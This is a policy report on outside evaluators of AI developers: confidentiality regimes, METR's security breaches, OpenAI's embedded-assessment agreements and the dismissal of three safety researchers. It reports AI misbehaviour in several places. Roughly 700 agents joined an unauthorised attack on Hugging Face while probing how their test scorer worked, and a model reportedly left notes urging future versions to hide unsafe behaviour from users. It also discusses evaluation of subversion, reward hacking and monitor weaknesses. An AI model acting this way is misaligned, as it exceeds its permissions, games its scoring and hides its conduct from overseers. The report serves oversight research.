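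In February 2025, METR listed eight companies with published policies on the risks of advanced AI. Four of them later took part in the first report. Amazon, Microsoft, the Emirati company G42 and Elon Musk's xAI did not. There is no public record of whether METR asked any of them to take part.

xAI's absence from the shared risk report is not evidence that it refused to take part. METR lists xAI among the companies that have given it model access and free usage for its evaluations and research, so the two have some relationship. Amazon has also run a pilot risk assessment with METR. Either company may have declined or dropped out, or METR may never have asked because four developers were enough for a first attempt.

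### Keeping four companies' secrets

METR is unlikely to settle the question in conversation. It warns staff in its confidentiality policy that even confirming they lack access to something can reveal information. METR sorts what it knows into six confidentiality levels, from public to "internally siloed". These cover its relationships with developers as well as their models. Staff put the level at the front of document titles and chat channel names so nobody has to remember it.

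At the most restricted level, METR researchers refer to an unreleased model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and to its developer as the "playful-panda lab", even when everyone in the room knows which company they mean. New employees rehearse deflecting awkward questions. Managers warn them about thin walls, meeting titles displayed outside conference rooms, and betting on public prediction markets when they may have inside knowledge. METR also keeps a log of slips and near misses.

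Under the same policy, METR's staff may comment on developers only on the basis of public information. Outside official communications, they are also supposed to avoid sweeping statements, such as that no company is close to a particular ability. This prevents leaks, but it also means that the people who know most about a company's safety practices can't use their private knowledge when they discuss them.

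A security breach can do more harm in a joint exercise because one evaluator holds the secrets of several competitors at once. Both security incidents that METR disclosed in August happened while it was working on the joint report or shortly after the assessment period ended.

In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server through an application that an AI had largely written. A flaw in the application silently turned off the login check and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker stole a key to one developer's public models and used it for three weeks. The key had no spending limit, and the usage would have cost about $600,000 if the developer had not given METR the credits for free. METR was slow to notice because its normal work also uses models very heavily.

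The May incident came closer to what developers fear. Someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to access advanced models. The hackers probed its public services and tried to trick its staff into giving up their passwords. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a tool for querying a database of test results. A bug in the tool could have revealed unpublished data, and the database wrongly included some outputs from sensitive models. METR took the tool offline when it first responded to the attack, then restored it a few days later without spotting the bug. An independent security researcher found the bug and told METR.

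The attackers had tried the tool in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug or obtained any non-public data. It also believes they did not reach its most sensitive category of information, which includes model designs, training methods, release dates and internal incidents. The security firm Calif checked METR's findings on the March theft. METR showed its account to several of the AI companies before publishing it and made minor wording changes at their request.

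These incidents make the developers' worries about leaks look reasonable. METR's internal barriers worked in March, when the researcher whose server was attacked had no access to sensitive material. But they failed in May, when someone put sensitive data in the wrong database, and METR avoided harm partly by luck. It has since hired a head of security and separated its public services from its internal systems.

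But both failures happened on computers outside the developers' control. An evaluator who works in the developer's office, on its hardware, has much less reason to keep sensitive files elsewhere. The incidents are therefore a stronger argument against giving an outside organisation documents and remote model access than against letting its staff work on site. On-site evaluators still leave with what they remember, though, and they may see more sensitive information than remote evaluators do.

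### What the documents leave unchecked

METR relied partly on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' written reasoning to look legible. A company can make such a statement sincerely and still be wrong, as Anthropic was in its first answer to a related question in 2025. With the developer's permission, an evaluator inside the company could look at the training records and talk to the engineers who ran the training.

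METR also counted "noteworthy absence of evidence", such as the lack of reports of certain kinds of behaviour. This evidence is stronger when someone has searched thoroughly. Suppose, hypothetically, that there is a 20% chance that a serious incident has occurred at a company. If staff have a 60% chance of noticing an incident and a 50% chance of telling the evaluator once they notice, the evaluator would hear of it 30% of the time. Hearing nothing would then lower the estimate only to about 15%. An evaluator who could search the company's records and would find 90% of such incidents could lower it to about 2% after finding nothing. The main advantage of a resident evaluator is this greater ability to detect incidents, and so to learn more from finding none. A resident can also follow up a stray remark or an unfamiliar system name, which might have exposed the contractor platforms missing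 from Anthropic's February report.

Interviews offer some of these benefits without placing an evaluator inside the company. For its November review of automated research at Anthropic, METR studied internal data and interviewed staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company had redacted a lot and accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that a fuller account would have helped competitors speed up too. METR learned much more than it had in the joint exercise, but readers still had to take a good part of its findings on trust.

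### Google, Meta and xAI since May

Google has proposed other forms of outside testing. In August, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, would trial tests in a cryptographically secured environment. This could ease fears of theft on both sides, but it does not let evaluators inspect the company that built the model.

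Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed an American standards body for advanced AI. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, compares it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokerage firms. She reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were discussing such a body in September. According to Cadena 3's *Google DeepMind inaugura un instituto para ampliar el debate*, developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Passing could later become a condition of release in the United States. The body would eventually write its own secret tests, so developers could not prepare their models for them. The plan would give outsiders more independence than they have now, but it centres on models about to be released, while the joint report dealt with what companies do with AI internally.

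Meta and xAI have made a more general promise. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that Meta, Google and xAI (under the name SpaceXAI) signed the White House accord in September. The signatories pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", which could mean either a short review of documents or a team working in the developer's offices. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticised the safety frameworks of five developers, including these three, for sometimes lacking genuinely independent audits.

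By late November, METR's list of publications included work inside Anthropic and OpenAI but none inside Google, Meta or xAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes agreements that OpenAI signed that month with four outside organisations. The other three companies appear to have announced nothing comparable. They may still have admitted someone, because small placements often stay private until they end. METR said in May that it hoped to arrange projects like its Anthropic placement at other companies.

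## OpenAI: six days on site, then four restricted agreements

METR also worked inside OpenAI in 2026, under tighter restrictions than it later had at Anthropic. In the summer, two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at the company investigating the attack on Hugging Face. In November, OpenAI announced placements for METR and three other organisations, and critics immediately asked whether these matched what its chief executive had promised.

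### Six days on the Hugging Face attack

According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, during a test of how well the agents could hack. METR's report on the inquiry, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that these agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the scorer (the program that marked the test) operated, and that stealing the answers seemed to be less of a motive.

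A developer can stop agents from stealing answers by moving the answers somewhere safer. But if training has taught agents to study whatever scores them, they will probably look for the scorer wherever it is, so the developer has to change the training.

OpenAI decided how long the investigators could stay. Mother Jones reports that the company first gave them two days on site and then invited them back twice. The investigators therefore needed OpenAI's goodwill while they were still collecting evidence about the company.

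Three people working for six days make 18 person-days, so 70,000 messages and files come to about 3,900 per person-day, or one every seven seconds in an eight-hour day. The investigators may have continued their analysis between visits, but even ten times as many days would have given them little more than a minute per item.

They gave much of the reading to AI agents instead. They acknowledged in their report that these agents have significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand, and often left out key details. He also said that good methods for overseeing large groups of agents did not yet exist.

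Relying on AI readers weakens the inquiry's findings about what the agents did not do more than its findings about what they did. If an AI reader reports that an agent proposed the attack in a particular message, a person can open the message and check, but nobody will know that the AI reader missed an important message unless a person rereads the material it dismissed. If the investigators had reread 600 randomly chosen dismissed items and found nothing important, they could have been about 95% confident that no more than 0.5% of the dismissed items mattered, but 0.5% of 70,000 is still 350.

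Over roughly the same weeks, METR and Redwood each had a researcher at OpenAI testing its internal monitoring of AI agents, and they found weaknesses that OpenAI says it has fixed. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. Both researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators could not independently tell readers what OpenAI had removed.

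### The September pledge

On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that he said the evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. This promise was fairly specific, since anyone can ask whether the evaluators can see what an OpenAI employee doing similar work can see.

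Several organisations then set out what such a promise should involve. On 21 September, GovAI, an AI policy research institute, published *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which recommended that developers start immediately with three subjects: how they monitor their internal agents, what security controls and permissions apply to those agents, and whether the models are aligned with their developers' aims. It also recommended that evaluators work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter and have a clear way to escalate disagreements.

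OpenAI published its own list of priorities around the same time. It named four areas for outsiders to examine and seven principles for them to follow (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle gives the developer time to fix a problem before the evaluator publishes it. Security researchers call this responsible disclosure, and it makes sense when publication would show attackers how to exploit a flaw, but less sense when the finding is that a company's safety tests are poor.

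Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, asked for more access. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo concluded that meaningful outside testing required the same access as an employee. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that placements may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in developers' decisions. Seven weeks later, Apollo accepted a placement with less access than it had said was necessary.

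### Four evaluators and their assignments

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit lab that studies how AI models behave. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works.

| Evaluator | Team and length, where reported | Subject | Planned publication |
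|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports |
| METR | – | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then a further test of monitoring | Public reporting |
| Transluce | On-site team for six weeks from early December | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | One report, with results for released models only |
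| Goodfire | – | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings as the work continues |

Apollo has the most clearly defined task. It will look for subversion, where a model secretly undermines the methods used to align or control it or its successors. OpenAI has already reported a possible example. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, a model called GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training, advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

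Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth, because a long record of apparently innocent behaviour is weak evidence against subversion if a model can plan it without revealing it in its reasoning.

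Apollo will have some of the material it needs to test these claims. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for attempts that score well. OpenAI will show Apollo results from this training, including the available reasoning and the rewards, so Apollo can check whether deceptive attempts scored well. Apollo can also query checkpoints, the copies of a model that OpenAI saves during training, to find out when a behaviour first appeared. But this access covers only the claims, models and periods the two sides have agreed on.

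METR's assignment is less settled. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying it "intends" to conduct two assessments with METR. The first will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that its own tests and monitors missed. METR will choose its own priorities within that run and can examine checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. OpenAI has agreed only preliminarily to the second assessment, another test of its monitoring. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed in October.

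Transluce will assess the tests OpenAI uses to look for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in unusual detail. Its staff will see a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' unedited reasoning. They can review selected tests, many transcripts and OpenAI's safety cases (written arguments that particular systems are safe enough). They may also run some of their own tests.

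Goodfire's role is closer to technical consulting. It will use its own software to monitor training runs and help fix undesired behaviour, and OpenAI says the results are mainly for its own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Turning down the offer shows some independence, but OpenAI could still influence Goodfire as a possible future buyer. The work may make OpenAI's models safer without the public learning much about OpenAI.

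### How the agreements work

Apollo and Transluce have published the most detail about their terms, which may not apply to all four organisations. The process starts with scope and staffing. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. Once inside, Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

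The evaluators work on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI gives Transluce devices, computing power and a temporary workspace, but no payment. It can withhold material from Apollo because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it could look bad.

OpenAI controls conversations with staff more tightly. It selects the employees Apollo can talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If any other employee approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI dismissed three researchers in a case involving informal contact with evaluators, which gives staff another reason for caution.

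Apollo cannot publish what it learns in a conversation, even an approved one, unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo has independent evidence. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system failed for a weekend, Apollo can look for the failure in the system's records and publish it if the records are clear. Otherwise, it can ask OpenAI to confirm the failure. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits the conclusions, but it cannot report the failure on the engineer's word.

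The attestation rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees can be mistaken and a casual remark is poor support for a public accusation. But it most restricts the use of information that staff know and nobody has written down, which is much of the reason for interviewing them. It may also expose the person who spoke. To request an attestation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it wants confirmed, and if only two approved contacts work on that monitoring system, OpenAI can easily guess who mentioned it. By contrast, METR could contact volunteers in private when it reviewed Anthropic's report in 2025.

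OpenAI receives the evaluators' report before publication and can request redactions. Under its agreement with Transluce, these requests can cover intellectual property and "other non-public information", which could describe almost everything an evaluator sees inside the company. Apollo's terms rule out redactions made only because a finding is unfavourable. Both organisations can tell readers if OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions. Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

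If Transluce objects to a restriction, it first raises the objection with its contact at OpenAI. It can then go to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee will receive the full, unredacted report, so people with some authority over OpenAI will see findings about internal models that the public won't. The published terms don't require the committee to tell anyone about those findings.

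OpenAI's protocols also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period is usually a required wait before someone takes a new job or assignment that would create a conflict of interest. It can stop an evaluator from carrying fresh secrets to a competitor, and it can discourage evaluators from going easy on a company they hope to join. It also makes scarce staff unavailable for other evaluations. For example, a six-month wait after a four-month placement would keep a researcher away from other developers for ten months.

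### What had changed since 2025

These rules are less restrictive than the ones OpenAI described a year earlier. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company reviewed and approved evaluators' publications for confidentiality and accuracy. It includes excerpts from contracts that required written approval before any publication. Under one excerpt, everything the evaluator produced and the terms of the contract were confidential, so the evaluator could not have told readers how restricted it was.

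By the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood could describe their access to OpenAI's monitoring system, but could not independently reveal redactions. In November, Apollo and Transluce published the main restrictions on their work before they had any results. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to disclose such restrictions "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the agreement. Readers can now make some allowance for what an evaluator could not see.

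Some of the old restrictions remain. The 2025 contracts treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, and the ban on Transluce publishing results about internal models has much the same effect.

The 2025 account also describes a useful practice that the November terms do not clearly require. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone could download, OpenAI asked outsiders to review how it had tested the model's worst possible uses. OpenAI changed its method in response to their comments, recorded which recommendations it had adopted, and explained why it had rejected the others. A similar duty to respond to embedded evaluators would help the public see whether the evaluators' work had any effect, which was one of Apollo's main concerns in September.

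### Whether OpenAI kept the promise

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators under all four agreements had very narrow assignments and that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees in any real sense. She also said that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

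Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that the company had the final say over much of the investigation and gave each evaluator different terms. Different terms are sensible when the assignments differ, but they make it harder for the evaluators to bargain together and for outsiders to tell whether OpenAI refused one organisation something it gave another.

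Anthropic's arrangement with METR shows how far OpenAI is from Altman's promise. The evaluation teams are similar in size, with six people each from Apollo and METR. But METR starts with the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, minus three closed categories, while OpenAI's evaluators start with nothing and receive the items on an agreed list. This difference matters a lot when a problem lies somewhere nobody has thought to look, as it did with Anthropic's contractor platforms.

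The agreements clearly cover two of GovAI's three areas, alignment and monitoring. None of the published assignments is mainly about the third, the security controls and permissions that limit what internal agents can do, although a failure of such controls allowed OpenAI's agents to reach Hugging Face. Transluce's six weeks fall well short of the continuous assessment GovAI recommended. Apollo could roughly meet the standard of quarterly reports if it publishes both of its reports during its four months.

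OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards. It told NPR that it expected to deepen the relationships over time, and that evaluators could ask to speak to employees outside the approved group and seek attestations for things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was already giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

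Ahmad has a point, because access to training checkpoints and unedited reasoning is much more than most outside evaluators had two years earlier. The lack of an agreed standard is a weaker defence. Transluce plans to document its working conditions using AEF-1, an existing standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and OpenAI could have drawn on proposals GovAI, Apollo and METR had published that autumn. More importantly, Altman had already chosen a standard in September when he promised access like an employee's.

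ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as linking the agreements to a different commitment, the White House accord, which calls only for an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The four agreements plausibly satisfy that. Mowshowitz points out that the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge, which he takes as a sign that OpenAI may be retreating from it. He still welcomes the agreements, since no one forced OpenAI to sign them and it chose credible evaluators. But the company was under plenty of pressure. California sued it the same week, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control.

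### Protecting secrets and shaping findings

OpenAI can justify nearly all of its restrictions as protection for confidential information, but some affect only what evaluators can take away or publish, while others affect what they can discover. Requiring evaluators to use OpenAI's devices protects secrets and interferes little with the evaluation, because it makes files harder to copy without hiding them from anyone who has permission to read them. Screening staff for security risks is similar, provided that OpenAI doesn't use it to exclude researchers who have criticised the company.

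Redactions can damage a report more, since they may remove the evidence behind a conclusion. But an evaluator who has already seen the evidence can still warn readers and give the committee the full report.

The ban on publishing results about internal models is harder to defend. Those results might reveal what a future product can do, which is a legitimate commercial secret. But the ban also covers a finding that an internal model deceives its developers, even if the evaluator could describe the deception without revealing anything about the product. The Hugging Face attack involved an unreleased prototype. Under Transluce's terms, an evaluator who had found a warning sign in it beforehand could have told OpenAI and the committee, but not Hugging Face or the public. A narrower rule could let evaluators report dangerous behaviour while leaving out the model's name and unrelated abilities.

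The lack of access to Slack is harder to judge. Internal messages may contain legal advice, personal matters and secrets from unrelated projects, so OpenAI has good reasons not to share all of them. But reading them helps evaluators learn which safeguards worry the engineers and which systems to ask about. OpenAI could let evaluators read the channels used by the teams they are studying and keep the rest closed.

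Limiting interviews to employees OpenAI approves probably affects the findings most. Suppose three of 300 employees know about a fault in a safeguard, and OpenAI picks 20 employees at random as contacts. The chance that the 20 include at least one of the three is only about 19%. If all 300 could approach the evaluators in confidence, and each of the three had an even chance of doing so, the evaluators would have about an 88% chance of hearing about the fault. If the evaluators had to tell OpenAI first, and this cut each person's chance of coming forward to one in ten, the chance of hearing about it would fall to about 27%.

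These numbers are invented, and a real list should do better than a random one because OpenAI would presumably choose contacts who know the subject. But neither OpenAI nor the evaluators can pick out the people who know about a problem that neither has heard of, so those people have to identify themselves. The rule adds little secrecy, because the evaluators already have confidentiality obligations and hear sensitive information from approved staff.

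In late November, people could judge the agreements mainly by their terms, because Transluce's team was not due at OpenAI until early December and Apollo had not announced a start date. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, using "broader and deeper" access, but they have not settled the details.

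## OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers: informal contact with evaluators

Evaluators can only ask for a document if they know it exists. A developer's staff know which files matter, which tests failed and which questions an official summary leaves open. Evaluators learn most of this only if somebody mentions it to them.

Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that testing had to be quick to avoid delaying the models' release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, takes this from a letter by 20 House Democrats, who cite The New York Times. The Democrats add that OpenAI did not mention the warnings when it answered an earlier letter from one of them in August. An evaluator who relied on OpenAI's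 written answers would have missed the warnings, but might have learned of them by talking informally with either employee.

Informal contact with outside evaluators depends on employees believing it is allowed. Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, after a leak investigation that examined their messages with an outside researcher. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October.

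### The leak investigation

Korbak worked on OpenAI's safety team, and Wang and Balesni worked on alignment, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. In 2025 all three helped write a paper urging developers to preserve their ability to read a model's written reasoning. By the summer of 2026, some AI company staff were discussing new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning.

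The fullest account of what followed is a Wall Street Journal article, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid the more opaque designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel, and by August he and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he shared their proposal with Greenblatt only after OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it, and that he removed company secrets first.

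As OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face inquiry, Korbak had a separate reason to talk to Greenblatt, whom METR had hired to help with the inquiry. The two communicated on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff questioned the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set their chats with him to delete messages automatically. A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

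Greenblatt denies giving The Information anything confidential, and METR has since hired him.

### What the two sides say

OpenAI says the researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said the investigation had found a breach that went beyond what the three had described publicly. They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) also reports OpenAI's claim that all three had violated policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

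The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in the Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. In their joint letter, reported in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three say they kept within the working norms of the time and discussed their outside contacts with board members and senior executives.

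Wang says OpenAI gave her a different reason, which was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she once needed this access for work, had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier, and opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. But an OpenAI spokeswoman then told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself.

Neither side denies that Korbak and Balesni talked to Greenblatt, or that some of them used Signal. OpenAI says it had not approved Signal, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. They disagree about whether any secret left the company and whether OpenAI has given its real reasons. Nobody has said publicly what the sensitive information was, who received it or what the further breach was.

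OpenAI's denial that it dismissed anyone for raising concerns doesn't answer Korbak's complaint, because it could still have dismissed someone for how he talked to an evaluator. Its comments about Signal suggest that the way the researchers communicated with an outsider did count against them. But this doesn't make the investigation a pretext, since OpenAI had good reason to look for a leak after a news story about one of its most closely guarded subjects. It may also have good reasons for not discussing former employees in public. Those reasons don't explain why, as the three say, it never told them in writing what they had mishandled, though legal caution might.

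On 29 October the House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why this was grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and set a deadline of 13 November. Full public answers would settle most of the open questions.

### Liaison, clarification and leaks

Staff can talk to an evaluator in three ways. In authorised liaison, the developer appoints someone to deal with the evaluator, as OpenAI appointed Korbak. In informal clarification, an employee answers a question during an agreed project without asking permission for that particular answer. In disclosure without permission, an employee shares something the developer has not agreed to share.

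Suppose an evaluator messages the developer's appointed contact to ask why two sets of records disagree. The contact replies that the first run crashed and the team restarted it with different settings. The developer has approved the contact and the subject, but perhaps not the app, and nobody has considered whether the settings are secret. If they reveal a new training method, the contact has leaked it while trying to help.

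Removing secrets from a document involves similar guesswork. Even with permission to discuss a proposal, the author has to judge what an expert could infer from the remaining text, and a security team reading it after a leak may disagree.

The employees who talk to evaluators most often carry the most risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that an employee answers 40 questions in a year and each answer has a 1% chance of later looking like a breach. The chance that at least one will is about 33%. If clearer rules cut the risk per answer to 0.1%, that chance falls to about 4%. An employee who sees the odds this way may stop answering lawful questions or refer each one to a lawyer, which in a six-day inquiry has nearly the same effect as not answering.

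Disappearing messages make matters worse for both sides. Korbak calls them a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley, and they limit what a thief could read on a stolen phone. But they also erase the record that might have cleared Korbak. A logged channel would solve this problem, but staff will be less candid if the developer can read the log. One compromise would be for someone independent of management to keep the log and open it only when there are specific grounds to suspect a leak.

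Anthropic has told its staff to share information with METR except in listed categories, one of which is model architecture. An Anthropic employee could therefore also get into trouble for discussing a model's design, but would know that beforehand. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz quotes the three researchers asking OpenAI for similarly clear rules, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". The November agreements, with their approved contacts and attestations, set some rules for the evaluators, mostly by restricting informal contact.

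### Whether staff have stopped talking

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organisations and to raise safety concerns. This is the most direct evidence of a chilling effect, but it is second-hand and comes from one side of the dispute. Several former employees expected a similar effect. Mowshowitz noticed that no current OpenAI employee had commented, which could be a sign of fear, but people often keep quiet about a colleague's dismissal for other reasons. OpenAI says many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations, but neither side has published any numbers.

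Interview numbers might not show whether the dismissals discouraged staff from talking to evaluators, either. When METR sought volunteers for private interviews at Anthropic in 2025, it had interviewed only one by the time it published, even though staff there had no dismissals of this kind to worry about. A low turnout at OpenAI would therefore prove little without an earlier figure for comparison. OpenAI also went ahead with its outside evaluators in November, although Korbak and Balesni had feared that it would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. Staff could still tell evaluators less, even if the company signs more agreements with them.

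The dismissals could discourage lawful contact with evaluators even if OpenAI was right about all three researchers. Colleagues who know only that the dismissals involved outsiders are safest avoiding outsiders altogether, whereas those who know that someone was dismissed for sending design details over a private app can avoid doing that. OpenAI could reduce this effect by describing the prohibited conduct in general terms, without saying who did what.

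In 2024, OpenAI dismissed two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information, as The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reports. Aschenbrenner later said in a podcast interview that the supposed leak was a document on safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after removing what he considered sensitive. Balesni's account of his own case is very similar. Mowshowitz thinks that giving Aschenbrenner a specific reason made OpenAI look worse, and that the episode may have influenced how it handled the 2026 dismissals.

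### Who may lawfully receive a warning

OpenAI's staff had already fought over the right to speak out. In May 2024 journalists revealed that departing employees could lose their vested shares under the company's exit agreements if they criticised it, and OpenAI dropped the terms. That July, whistleblowers said they had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, about OpenAI's severance and non-disclosure agreements, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024).

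Between these two events, current and former employees of OpenAI and other developers published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* describes their concern about weak oversight and a lack of whistleblower protections. The employees asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. Legislators have since done much more to support reporting to boards and regulators than to independent organisations.

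| Law | Status | Who may receive a protected report | Does a private evaluator count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and certain colleagues with power to investigate or correct the problem | No |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Applies to breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026 | The employer's reporting channel or an authority; the public in limited circumstances | Only if it runs the employer's reporting channel |
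| US Defend Trade Secrets Act | In force since 2016 | An official or a lawyer, in confidence; a court, under seal | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Federal bill introduced in May 2025; apparently not enacted | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress and managers | No |

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, but only if they have reasonable cause to believe that their information reveals a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk under the act is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An explanation of why two sets of records disagree would rarely meet these conditions, so adding METR to the list of recipients for protected disclosures would not by itself protect employees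 who give it such explanations.

The European directive covers breaches of law, so it may not cover a risky but lawful model design. Employees can go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or immediately if employees reasonably believe the public interest is in imminent or manifest danger. A confidential message to an evaluator is not a public disclosure, so an employee could be protected for telling a newspaper but not for telling METR. However, employers may appoint an outside body to run their internal reporting channel, and nothing obvious stops them from appointing an evaluator.

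The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives people immunity from trade secret claims when they report a suspected violation of law, but does not in itself stop an employer from dismissing them. The federal bill would give employees more protection, covering those who report a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger even if the company has broken no law. Its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, questioned OpenAI about its staff agreements in 2024. If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

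Under these rules, the legal position of the three depends heavily on why OpenAI dismissed them. Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason was how he talked to METR, but he says he believes the real reason was his months of raising concerns about losing the ability to monitor what agents think. SB 53 could protect concerns raised with managers if they met its threshold. If an employee showed that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. SB 53 would offer Korbak much less protection if OpenAI dismissed him for how he talked to METR.

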